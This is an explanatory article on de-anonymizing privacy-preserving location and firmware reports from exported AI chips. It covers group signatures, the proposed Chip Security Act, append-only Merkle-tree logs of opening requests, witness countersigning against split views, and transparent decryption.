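# Public logs and records of when AI chips are de-anonymized

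## Anonymous chip reports and the power to identify the chip

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run large AI models. Governments that restrict their export want to know where the chips end up, and a chip can help by reporting its rough location or the firmware it runs without revealing its identity. Normally, a trusted body holds a key that can recover the identity when necessary, for example if a chip turns up in a country where it isn't allowed. Recovering the identity is called de-anonymization, or *opening*, and the body that holds the key is the *opening authority*. Public records of openings let outsiders check that the opening authority has used its key, how often, and with whose approval, without having to take its word for it.

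### What a chip can prove about itself

An *attestation* is a signed statement by a chip about its own hardware, firmware, location or activity. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the chip and certifies the matching public key. When someone asks about the chip's state, the chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its loaded firmware and signs it together with a random number supplied by the questioner. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The questioner then checks the signature against the certificate. This is ordinary technology. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Google, which remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

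Locating the chip takes one more step, which the researcher Erich Grunewald describes in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 article in Transformer. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server. A smuggler who has not extracted the chip's key can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but not nearer. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants to make such checks compulsory, says they are precise to about 50 miles.

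In this plain form, the signature identifies the chip. Each public key belongs to one chip, so anyone who can check today's report can also recognise the same chip tomorrow. The *operator*, the company or institution that owns or runs the chip, may well object to this. From daily reports with recognisable signatures, readers can work out how many chips a company has, when it expands, and when it moves hardware between sites. Competitors and suppliers would pay for that information.

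Foreign operators may also worry that another country's government is reading the reports. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors after American legislators proposed tracking, according to Transformer, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. A ping requires neither, but the suspicion has some basis. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from 2024, raised the possibility that regulators might one day remotely lock or throttle chips in restricted places. A regulator would have to identify a particular chip to lock it.

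### How a group signature hides the chip

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Any member of a group can sign on the group's behalf. Readers can check that some member signed, but they can't tell which one, or whether two signatures came from the same member. One common construction, applied to chips, goes like this:

1. At manufacture, an issuer gives chip number *i* a credential, which is the issuer's signature on *i* and on a secret that only the chip holds.
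2. To report a fact *m* ("I am within 80 km of this server"), the chip encrypts *i* under the opening authority's public key. Call the result *C*. The encryption is randomised, so the same chip produces a different *C* each time.
3. The chip adds a *zero-knowledge proof* π, a proof that a statement about secret data is true which reveals nothing else about the data. The statement here is that the chip holds a valid credential for the very number inside *C*. The proof also binds *m*, so nobody can attach it to a different report.
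4. The *anonymous report* is the triple (*m*, *C*, π). Anyone with the group's public key can check π.
5. To open the report, the opening authority decrypts *C* and obtains *i*. It can add a proof that it decrypted correctly, which stops it from pinning the report on an innocent chip.

The signature hides only the chip's number. Readers can still identify the operator if the report comes from a known company's internet address, or if it gives the chip's location as an 80-kilometre circle containing a single data centre. A real system would need relays and coarse locations as well as good cryptography.

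An anonymous reporting scheme can also be built without an opening key, so that nobody can ever learn which chip sent a report. The security modules in many ordinary computers support one such scheme, direct anonymous attestation. An export-control agency would probably not accept this design, because investigators couldn't trace the sale of a genuine chip that reported from the wrong country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

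The opening key therefore stays, and whoever holds it can use it secretly. Opening a report is just decryption, so the holder can do it to a copy on a laptop with no network connection, leaving the report, the chip and the operator's systems unchanged. A group signature by itself gives the operator no way to find out. Splitting the key among several *trustees*, so that a minimum number must cooperate, prevents any one of them from opening a report alone, but enough trustees working together can still do it secretly.

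### An invented example

Suppose 200 operators hold 1,000,000 chips, an average of 5,000 each, and every chip sends one anonymous report a day, for a total of 365 million reports a year. Five trustees hold shares of the opening key, and any three of them can open a report, so ten different groups of three can do it. An *order* is the legal decision that authorizes one or more openings. In a normal year, the trustees open 480 reports from 150 chips under 120 orders.

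These openings are rare, affecting about one report in 760,000 and one chip in 6,700. An operator with 5,000 chips would expect fewer than one of them to be identified in a year if orders were spread evenly, which they wouldn't be. The cryptography does not limit the number of openings. If three trustees colluded and their computers could open a thousand reports a second (an assumed figure), they could identify the sender of every report from the year in a little over four days.

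A useful record would have to expose several kinds of misuse, and they leave quite different traces.

- Opening without an order. Three trustees, perhaps under pressure from the same government, open a report that no order covers. To catch this, somebody must be able to compare the openings that took place with the openings that a judge or official authorized.
- Opening on a false pretext. An investigator swears to a suspicion of smuggling and really wants to know which company is building a large cluster. The order is valid and all five trustees may act in good faith. Only a reader who later sets the stated reason beside the facts can find the lie.
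- Opening in bulk. A loosely worded order takes in every report from one region on one day. Even a bare yearly total would show this one, because the 480 would become tens of thousands.
- Passing identities on. The opening is lawful, and then the chip's identity travels to an intelligence service, or to a rival firm. Copying a name involves no key, so a record of openings can at best establish who received the name first.
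- Falsifying the record. Officials backdate an order, delete an entry, or show the operator one version of the record and the auditor another.

Threshold keys help against the first and the third if at least three of the five trustees are honest and check what they are opening. They do little to stop a plausible lie in an affidavit and nothing to stop gossip afterwards.

### Chip tracking in December 2026

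Most of the systems now in use or under discussion identify the chip outright. In the ping that Grunewald describes, the server is supposed to identify which chip answered, and researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The article also reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia's staff privately told him compulsory tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia's trade association had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

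The mandates come from the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some check on the location of exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill in May 2025. A House committee approved a later version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs the bill. By July the plan was to include it in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, two other chip measures, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Semafor reported White House opposition in August. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). These are presumably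 the same three bills as in July. The final text was still to come on 4 December, so the act is close to passage but is not law.

The details here come from an earlier wording of the act, which the negotiators may since have changed. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the act as an addition to the House defence bill on 28 June. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre chips. This could be a periodic on-site audit, an attestation by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, a ping, or any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip. Chips inside the United States are exempt. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version requires only one mechanism and lets Commerce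 choose which. Anonymous reports with an opening key could perhaps qualify under the open-ended option.

#### Who would hold the data

The amendment would also allow, but not require, the Secretary to verify the ownership and location of any exported chip and to keep a record of covered chips with "the location and current end-user of each such product". Cotton (2025), in *Chip Security Act*, includes the same power but would require only holders of export licences to supply the information. Huizenga's text of June 2026 could require it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. Even the drafters were unsure what the record should contain. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a discussion draft, includes a drafter's bracketed question: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The later text addresses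 this with a couple of examples.

Neither Cotton's bill nor the June amendment requires anyone to log who consults this record, tell operators that officials have looked up their chips, or publish how often that happens. The reports Commerce would have to send Congress would cover which mechanisms work, what they cost and how easily smugglers could defeat them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) allows for ten more employees and $12 million through 2031 to write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare those reports, but does not include auditing access to the data among the tasks.

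The June amendment also adopts the confidentiality rule of existing export-control law, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*. Under that rule, the government withholds from the public what it obtains through licensing, reporting requirements and enforcement, unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can demand the information, but the committee may not disclose confidential submissions further unless the full committee decides that secrecy harms the national interest. Within the government, officials must share information relevant to enforcement with other enforcement agencies, subject to the protection of sources and methods, and may share it case by case with agencies that have no enforcement role. Some of what an operator would consider passing identities on is therefore normal procedure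 under this law.

It is less clear that the rule would stop Commerce from publishing a count of its own lookups. The rule covers information "submitted or obtained", and such a count is arguably neither. If so, Commerce could publish the count, though the bill doesn't require this.

Commerce need not run the system itself. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre (September 2026), favours a centralized ping system in which one entity knows the intended location of every chip, even as the chip changes hands. That entity could be the export-control bureau within Commerce, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The government would then not receive the raw signals directly. The system would also store the locations of the world's exported AI chips in one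 place, and whoever runs the servers could look them up as quietly as an official could.

#### The argument about surveillance

Supporters of the act deny that it is a surveillance measure. The CAIS Action Fund says that companies, not the government, would prove that chips are where they should be, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that companies would only detect and report possible diversion. This seems a fair description of the ping, since a delay measurement exposes none of the data that the chip is processing. But it leaves out the power in the act to keep a record of every chip's location and user.

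The CAIS Action Fund also overstates the protection against kill switches when it writes that the act "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it relies on is a rule of construction, not a ban. In the June wording, nothing in the section may be read as *directing* the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch.

The critics' main complaint is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would open new weaknesses in the chips and in the systems that depend on them. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, adds that the costs would fall on trusted American firms, and prefers better vetting of customers and resellers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that some critics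 invoke the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware with a built-in way for the authorities to read the traffic. The comparison is weak for a ping, which decrypts nobody's messages, but it fits anonymous reports with an opening key better. Two federal agencies were to hold the halves of each Clipper key and release them only on legal authority, and users had no way to check that the agencies followed this rule.

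This debate is mostly about what goes into the chip, and much less about the database or the people who can search it.

### Where the designs come from

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published scheme that combines anonymous chip reports with a record of each time a report is opened to identify the chip. The parts exist separately, in fields that developed them for other purposes. Web security contributed the append-only public log, after companies that vouch for websites had issued false certificates without anyone noticing. Research on wiretapping and other secret court orders contributed ways to fix the content of a sealed order now and disclose it later. Work on anonymous credentials contributed the group signature itself and ways to hold accountable anyone who opens a signature to identify the signer.

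Logs designed for website certificates don't fit this use perfectly. A website's certificate is public from the first day, so its owner can check the log and spot a forgery at once. The fact that a chip's report has been de-anonymized may have to stay secret for months while investigators follow the chip. During that time, the chip's operator can't be allowed to recognise its own entry, even though it has the best reason to check the log.

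## Append-only logs of opening requests

A *transparency log* is a public list that its keeper can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without being detected. For AI chips, each entry would record a request to open one anonymous report, so the invented system would produce 480 entries a year. The *log keeper*, whoever runs the list, might be a court registry, a contractor or the export-control agency itself. Officials who wanted to backdate an order or delete an entry would need the log keeper's help, so the design has to work even if the log keeper is dishonest.

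### Building the tree

Transparency logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes of hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into 32 bytes, and the security of the log rests on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same output. In the invented system, the first eight requests of a year would arrive in about six days. The log keeper turns them into a tree as follows, where H is the hash function and commas join the inputs end to end:

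1. Hash each request with a 0 in front: h1 = H(0, request 1), and so on up to h8.
2. Hash neighbouring results in pairs with a 1 in front: h12 = H(1, h1, h2), then h34, h56 and h78.
3. Do the same with those four: h1234 = H(1, h12, h34) and h5678 = H(1, h56, h78).
4. Hash the last two: root = H(1, h1234, h5678).

```
                     root
              /                \
         h1234                  h5678
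        /     \                /     \
     h12       h34          h56       h78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies this method for logs of website certificates. The 0s and 1s prevent anyone from passing off a hash from inside the tree as an entry. The log keeper then signs the root together with the number of entries to make a *tree head*. Changing one word of request 3 would change h3, h34, h1234 and the root, so a single tree head commits the log keeper to all eight requests and their order.

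Suppose a court clerk wants to confirm that request 3 is in the log. She has her own copy of the request and the current tree head. The log keeper sends her an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the three hashes h4, h12 and h5678. She computes h3 from her copy, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If her root equals the one in the tree head, the third of the eight entries is her request, word for word. She sees only hashes of the other seven requests.

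A *consistency proof* compares an earlier version of the log with a later one. Suppose a journalist saved the tree head when the log had four entries and its root was h1234, and the log now has eight. The log keeper sends one hash, h5678, and the journalist combines it with the saved root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order, and the log keeper has only added entries after them. This proof is unusually short because four is a power of two. Going from six entries to eight takes three hashes (h56, h78 and h1234) because the old root does not appear in the new tree.

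Proofs grow slowly with the log. A tree of 480 entries has nine levels of hashing above the leaves, because 2⁹ is 512, so an inclusion proof needs at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most ten. After ten years and 4,800 entries, an inclusion proof would need at most 13. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), which introduced this use of the tree, reports a 3 KB proof for one event in a log of 80 million. The older method, a chain in which each entry contains the previous entry's hash, might have needed 800 MB.

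A *monitor*, anyone who reads the entries to look for wrongdoing, gains little from short proofs when the log is this small, because they could download the whole log and recompute the root in a moment. Short proofs are useful to people and machines that can't hold the log or shouldn't read all of it, such as an official cleared to see one request or a trustee's device that stores only the last tree head.

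### What an entry should contain

Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018) proposed the closest published design, VAMS, in *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data*. They designed it for access to medical files and police requests for phone records. Everyone can see that an entry exists, but its private fields are encrypted, and only the person concerned and the auditors can read them. The requester signs the entry, so it can serve as evidence later. A chip log could use much the same fields, with different rules about who sees them.

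| Field | What it is for | Visible while the order is secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Shows whether the request came before the opening | Yes, perhaps rounded to the day |
| Requesting body, with its signature | Identifies who is responsible | Hidden if the name would give the case away |
| Legal basis | Names the clause of law that allows the opening | Yes |
| Hash of the anonymous report | Ties the request to one report and no other | Only with a secret random number mixed in |
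| Link to the order | Lets a later reader match 480 openings to 120 orders | Only as a commitment |

The report hash needs the most care because an operator can keep copies of everything its chips send, about 1.8 million reports a year for 5,000 chips. The operator could hash them all on a laptop in seconds, and if one matched the log, it would know that investigators were interested in one of its chips. To prevent this, the requester adds a long random number to the report before hashing it and files the number with the court, which can disclose it once secrecy ends. The link to the order is made the same way and is a *commitment*, a published value that hides a document but fixes its content. If four entries under one order carried the same commitment, readers could see that they belonged together, so each entry needs a fresh random number. Until the court discloses those numbers, outsiders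 can't tell from the links how many orders there were.

VAMS also gives each entry a different label, which only the parties to the request can compute. The label lets the person concerned find their own entries without asking anyone. This suits medical records but not a secret smuggling investigation, because the suspect could find the request.

Encrypting the private fields is risky because a public log is permanent and anyone can copy it. If a decryption key leaks in ten years, every old entry becomes readable. Commitments are safer because the documents stay at the court and the log contains nothing to decrypt. But if the court loses an order, the commitment shows only that the order once existed.

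The log also needs a rule for emergencies. Hicks and colleagues note that officials in their setting authorize urgent requests orally and do the paperwork afterwards. An append-only log can record such a request in two entries, one when it is made and another that adds the order. A monitor can then count the requests that never got a second entry.

### When the log keeper grows two trees

Every check so far takes place within one tree, so a log keeper can get around them by keeping two trees and showing them to different people. This fraud is called a *split view*. Suppose the log has 300 entries, and officials want a report opened without any outside monitor seeing the request. The log keeper adds that request as entry 301 in the tree shown to the trustees, and adds an ordinary request as entry 301 in the tree shown to everyone else. Both tree heads carry valid signatures, and both trees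 are consistent with the first 300 entries. The log keeper needs the second tree only if the trustees ask for a log proof before they decrypt. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log keeper can get around their audits in this way, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

A split view is hard to maintain. The two trees can never merge again, because no consistency proof leads from one version of entry 301 to any later head of the other tree. The log keeper therefore has to keep every reader on their original branch permanently. If two readers from different branches ever compare tree heads, they will have two signed heads of the same size with different roots, which anyone can verify as evidence of fraud. *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs (Hicks 2023), cites a proof that nobody can frame an honest log keeper in Certificate Transparency.

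Comparing notes in this way is called *gossip*. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) considers attacks by a government that controls the log. It finds that even a national firewall would probably not hide a split, because one user who takes a device abroad and connects to a participating server is enough to reveal it. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) would have routers collect the tree heads that pass through them, so that ordinary users don't have to do anything. However, a log keeper under suspicion can avoid leaving signed evidence by not answering instead of sending a bad proof.

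Gossip should be easier for chip operators than it is on the web. There are only 200 of them, and many do business with each other. They can phone each other, and each could post the day's tree head on its own website. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) addresses a much harder case, in which users communicate mostly through the server they are trying to check. Its protocol has friends vouch for one another's keys and assumes that every user is always online. The paper presents it as a first feasibility result.

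The trustees also have to take part, because they see the other branch. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes trustees that sign the latest root they have seen for anyone who sends a fresh number, so operators could compare that root with their own.

Even when gossip works well, it works too late to protect the anonymity of the chip that officials wanted to identify. If a certificate authority issues a false certificate and someone notices a week later, browsers can stop accepting it, but once an investigator knows which company owns a chip, nobody can undo that.

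### How witnesses prevent a split

A *witness* is an independent party that checks and countersigns tree heads before anyone relies on them. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the witness stores only the latest tree head it signed for each log. The log keeper sends a new head with a consistency proof from the old one. The witness checks the log keeper's signature, checks that the proof starts from the stored head, and verifies the proof. It then stores the new head before returning its own signature with the time.

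An honest witness that has signed one version of entry 301 will never sign the other, because no valid proof connects the two. Readers decide in advance which witnesses they trust and how many signatures they require, and ignore any tree head with fewer. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) shows that witnesses can reach a loose form of agreement without talking to each other, and that this is enough to prevent split views, whereas gossip would only detect them afterwards.

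A log keeper could also keep showing the public an old tree head while adding entries out of sight. The time in each signature helps against this, because readers can refuse any tree head whose signatures are more than, say, a day old. A witness that has already signed a larger tree won't put a fresh date on a smaller one.

#### How many would have to collude

Suppose there are *N* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures. To create a split view, the log keeper needs *k* signatures on each of two branches, or 2*k* in total. Dishonest witnesses can sign both branches, while honest witnesses sign only the branch they are shown. The log keeper can divide the honest witnesses between the two branches, so with *c* dishonest witnesses it can collect at most 2*c* + (*N* − *c*) = *N* + *c* signatures. A split view therefore requires at least 2*k* − *N* dishonest witnesses, besides the log keeper.

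| Witnesses (*N*) | Signatures required (*k*) | Colluding witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses who can halt the log by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the first row, where readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, a log keeper needs only one corrupt witness to get enough signatures on two different branches. The log keeper shows branch A to two of the honest witnesses and branch B to the other two. The corrupt witness signs both, so each branch gets three signatures. If readers require half the signatures or fewer, the log keeper can do this without a corrupt witness.

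Requiring more signatures makes the fraud harder but gives each witness more power to obstruct. If six of the seven witnesses must sign and the trustees won't open anything without a fully countersigned tree head, two witnesses could block every investigation by refusing to sign. Requiring five of seven seems a reasonable compromise, because both the fraud and the obstruction would then take three witnesses.

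#### Who could do the job

Suppose the United States Department of Commerce keeps the log, and an operator in Malaysia or the Gulf wants to know if it can rely on the witnesses. The operator needs to know how many of them the American government could order to sign two branches in secret. Seven American universities would give it little assurance, even if all of them were honest.

Foreign institutions can act as witnesses because a witness handles only hashes and an entry count, never the entries. The *tlog cosignature* specification defines the countersignature as a statement about the largest consistent tree the witness has seen for a given log at a given time. The witness does learn how many requests come in and roughly when, though the log keeper could blur the timing by submitting one tree head a day. A court in Singapore or a data-protection authority in Europe could countersign without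 access to anyone's secrets.

One workable arrangement might be for the exporting government to name two witnesses, the operators to name two, and both sides to agree on the other three. If five signatures are required, neither side's pair can split or halt the log alone. Either pair could still do so by winning over one of the three neutral witnesses, which may not be very hard. But a witness that signs both branches of a split log leaves two contradictory statements under its own name, and it has to expect that someone will eventually compare them.

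Counting witness machines instead of institutions would give a false sense of security. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source boxes held by trusted custodians. One team, Google's TrustFabric, is behind all of them, and the article counts the network as one "reputational unit" and calls for more. To a suspicious foreign operator, the 15 devices are closer to one witness than to 15. Google also runs its own AI chips, so it would be an interested party.

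Every operator can also run its own witness, which doesn't count towards the five signatures. This would at least give the operator a dated record of the tree heads it had seen, to compare with what others saw.

### From the history tree to witness networks

Crosby and Wallach wrote about business and government records, where insiders have both the access and the motive to rewrite the log. Unlike earlier designs, their *history tree* does not assume that whoever builds the log is honest. They also insisted that logs be audited, because a log keeper who knows that nobody will audit an entry can tamper with it freely. In 2009, their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, compared with 1.3 a day for the chip log.

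Certificate Transparency adopted essentially the same tree for the web. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, submit each certificate to a log and get back a signed timestamp. Browsers can refuse certificates without one. The specification by Laurie and colleagues still has "experimental" status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, although logging has long been routine.

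The software for running a log is mature in 2026. Newer certificate logs publish their trees as *tiles*, fixed blocks of hashes that an ordinary web server can serve and cache. Suvorov (2026), in *Static CT Logs*, tested a monitor against such logs in March and found that most of them run either Sunlight or TesseraCT. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes adding a transparency log to a small public service in under 500 lines of code. A log of 480 entries a year would take little engineering work.

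Witness networks are further behind. In spring 2026 Google offered witnesses for development and staging on a best-effort basis and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page also lists a testing witness and a staging witness, which the company runs as a courtesy. The witness protocol doesn't yet specify how monitors should collect tree heads from witnesses when the log keeper won't pass them on. An export-control agency that wanted witnesses with guaranteed service in 2026 would probably have to recruit and pay for its own.

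The biggest change under way is in web certificates. At present, an authority signs a certificate and then logs it. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from July, reverses this sequence. Under the draft, the authority certifies a website by entering it in the log, and the certificate consists of the entry, an inclusion proof and a set of countersignatures, so an unlogged certificate can't exist. A chip system would benefit from the same property for its de-anonymization orders.

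The draft also distinguishes plain witnesses from *mirrors*, which keep a full copy of the log. A witness takes few resources to run, but its signature doesn't guarantee that an entry will stay available. A log keeper could publish a root that covers entry 301 and then claim to have lost the entry, and every countersignature would remain valid. A mirror can't update its copy until it has the entry. Since the chip log contains mostly commitments, foreign mirrors could hold copies at little risk.

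Chrome plans to accept these certificates in production in 2027. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) requires at least two signatures during the test phase, one from the authority and one from a recognised mirror, and the production rule is the same. By the arithmetic above, a single outside signature can't prevent a split view if there is more than one mirror to choose from. Benjamin and colleagues therefore tell monitors to compare the tree heads of every accepted countersigner. Detection after the fact is enough for the web, but a chip log that copied Chrome's rule would be too weak.

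Countersignatures also take up the most space. The witness protocol now recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, at 2,420 bytes per signature. Five signatures come to about 12 KB, roughly 40 times the size of the inclusion proof. At 480 openings a year, the countersignatures still total less than 6 MB annually.

The nearest general standard for the format of the entries is the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2025), a draft for logging signed statements about products in any supply chain. Signed orders would fit it fairly easily. The IETF's *CLL* (2026), an August draft, covers logs whose keeper also writes the entries, with outside witnesses to check them, so it would suit an agency that logs its own requests. Neither draft deals with sealed orders. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) proposes logging hardware benchmarks and using a second chip as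 a witness that reproduces the result. That works for measurements, but nobody can rerun a judge's decision, so a log of orders needs institutions as witnesses.

### Would a blockchain do better?

A blockchain is also an append-only list, but many computers maintain it jointly and agree on each addition. Hicks and colleagues built one prototype of VAMS on Hyperledger Fabric, a *permissioned* blockchain that only approved organisations can join, and another on Trillian, Google's open-source log software. On the blockchain, everyone sees the same sequence of entries as long as the ordering service keeps its members in agreement. Trillian has no such agreement process, so readers have to compare tree heads to check that they see the same log.

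| | Witnessed log | Permissioned blockchain | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One server, plus witnesses that each store one tree head | Several organisations keep copies and run the agreement software | Every full node processes every entry, and the writer pays a fee |
| Delay | Seconds | Usually seconds | On Bitcoin, ten minutes for one block and by custom an hour for safety |
| Readers have to trust that | fewer than 2*k* − *N* witnesses collude with the log keeper | enough of the member organisations are honest | nobody controls most of the computing power or stake |

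Most of the delay in a witnessed log comes from waiting for countersignatures. In 2024 Sigsum, an open-source log project, planned to allow five to ten seconds for collecting them. Even an hour's delay would hardly matter for a request to de-anonymize a chip, except perhaps in an emergency, because investigators would already have waited days for an order.

Blockchains are worth using when many people who distrust each other all want to write, and when the order of entries decides who gets the money. A chip log has one writer, and nobody is competing for a place in the order. A permissioned blockchain also requires deciding who the members are, which is the same problem as deciding who the witnesses are, and it adds more software to maintain.

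The main attraction of a public blockchain is that no government chooses the participants, which might persuade an operator who trusts none of the proposed witnesses. Keeping the ordinary log and writing its tree head to a public blockchain once a day would provide most of this benefit cheaply. This takes 365 small transactions a year, however many reports the trustees open. A split view would then be detected within a day or so if the trustees and the operators both check the chain. Preventing one would still require the five witnesses' signatures.

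### Openings that never reach the log

Witnesses and proofs protect entries once they are made, but an entry can be false from the start. If an investigator invents a suspicion of smuggling and logs it, the entry still gets a valid inclusion proof. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates the checks on how the log operates from the check on what its entries mean, and warns that people often skip one of these checks because they believe the log is already verified.

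An opening may also leave no entry. If three trustees decrypt a report in secret, the log will still pass every later check, because nobody has altered it. Hicks and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agency requesting data and the company holding it do not collude, since together they could bypass the log. That assumption may be acceptable for phone records, because the police and the phone company are separate organisations with different interests. In the chip system, the trustees take the phone company's role, and a government that pressures the investigators may well pressure three trustees too.

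Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because browsers that require logging reject certificates that aren't in a log, which makes an unlogged false certificate of little use to a forger. But a chip's identity is just as useful to an investigator whether or not the opening is logged. Only the trustees can enforce logging as browsers do, by refusing to decrypt a report until they have proof that the request is in the log.

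## Making an opening impossible without a log entry

In *transparent decryption*, the machine that holds the key checks the log first and decrypts only if the request is there. Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, explains the aim with a story from his teens. His parents wanted to know where he was in the evening in case he didn't return, and he didn't want to tell them. So he left the details in a sealed envelope. If he came home on time, he could take it back and see that nobody had opened it.

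A digital file has no physical seal to show whether it has been opened, so Ryan's design keeps the key inside a hardware device. The key never leaves the device, which uses it only for requests already in a public log. Cheval and colleagues describe a version in which several trustees hold shares of the key, and they used software to prove that a simplified form of this version works.

### What each trustee's machine does

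In this version, a trustee might be a charity or a foundation that runs an automatic machine. The machine stores only three things: the last tree head it accepted, a share of the opening key, and a signing key of its own. It runs two short protocols. One of them decrypts:

1. Receive a request, a new tree head, an inclusion proof and a consistency proof.
2. Check that the request is in the log under the new tree head.
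3. Check that the new log extends the one under the stored tree head.
4. If both checks succeed, use the key share to compute this trustee's part of the decryption.
5. Replace the stored tree head with the new one.
6. Output the part.

The other protocol lets outsiders find out which log the machine has been following:

1. Receive a fresh value that nobody could have predicted.
2. Sign this value together with the stored tree head.
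3. Output the signature.

Suppose an investigator has an order to open a report sent by a chip in the wrong country, and the log has 300 entries. The log keeper adds the request as entry 301. The investigator sends trustees 1, 2 and 4 the report, the new tree head and two proofs each. If trustee 4 last took part at entry 290, its machine needs a consistency proof from entry 290, while the others may need one from entry 300. Each machine's two proofs together contain at most 19 hashes. All three machines return their parts, and the investigator combines them.

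The parts open only this report. In threshold ElGamal, a common encryption scheme for this purpose, the chip's encrypted number consists of two values, *A* = *g*^*r* and *B* = *M* × *y*^*r*. Here *M* encodes the chip's number, *y* is the public opening key, *g* is a fixed public value, and *r* is a random number that the chip picks for each report. A trustee with key share *s* returns the part *A*^*s*. Any three parts are enough to compute *y*^*r*, and dividing *B* by *y*^*r* gives *M*. The next report has a different *r*, so the old parts can't open it. The trustees don't learn which chip it was unless they pool their parts too.

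#### Adapting the protocols to chips

In the basic design, the log contains the encrypted message, so the sender can see that someone has asked to decrypt it. In a chip log this would warn a smuggler, so the log would contain a commitment to the report instead, and the investigator would give the machines the random number they need to recompute the commitment. Ryan allows for a similar log entry that nobody can tie to a particular message. Users can then see how many messages someone has decrypted, but not which ones.

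Ryan's device also accepts a set of requests at once. If a chip log recorded such a set as a single entry, opening 10,000 reports would look the same as opening one. The machines should therefore require one entry per report. The normal rate is 1.3 reports a day, so they could also limit openings to, say, 20 a day.

Neither protocol checks whether the request is lawful. Ryan leaves who may ask, and in what circumstances, to access controls on top of the device. A chip system could at least have the machines check a judge's signature on the order. This would stop requests made without an order, but not requests made with an order that an investigator obtained by lying.

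### The property that ProVerif proved

Cheval and colleagues state the guarantee roughly as follows. Suppose an honest person encrypts a secret and somebody else later learns it. If the person can then read the log and its proofs check out, they will find the request to decrypt that secret in the log.

They proved this with ProVerif, a program that analyses a protocol for any number of runs against an attacker who controls the network. Here the attacker also controls the investigator and the log keeper, so the result doesn't depend on trusting either of them. It does depend on the trustees behaving correctly, and ProVerif assumes the cryptography can't be broken.

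Merkle trees were the difficult part, because their recursive structure can keep ProVerif running forever. Earlier proofs about similar systems had avoided this by treating the log as a simple list or a trusted database. Cheval and colleagues instead listed seven facts that an append-only log should satisfy, for example that an entry stays provable after the log grows, and showed that Merkle trees satisfy them. They then proved the protocol secure assuming only those seven facts about the log, plus some assumptions about how a trustee's memory behaves. The models run in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

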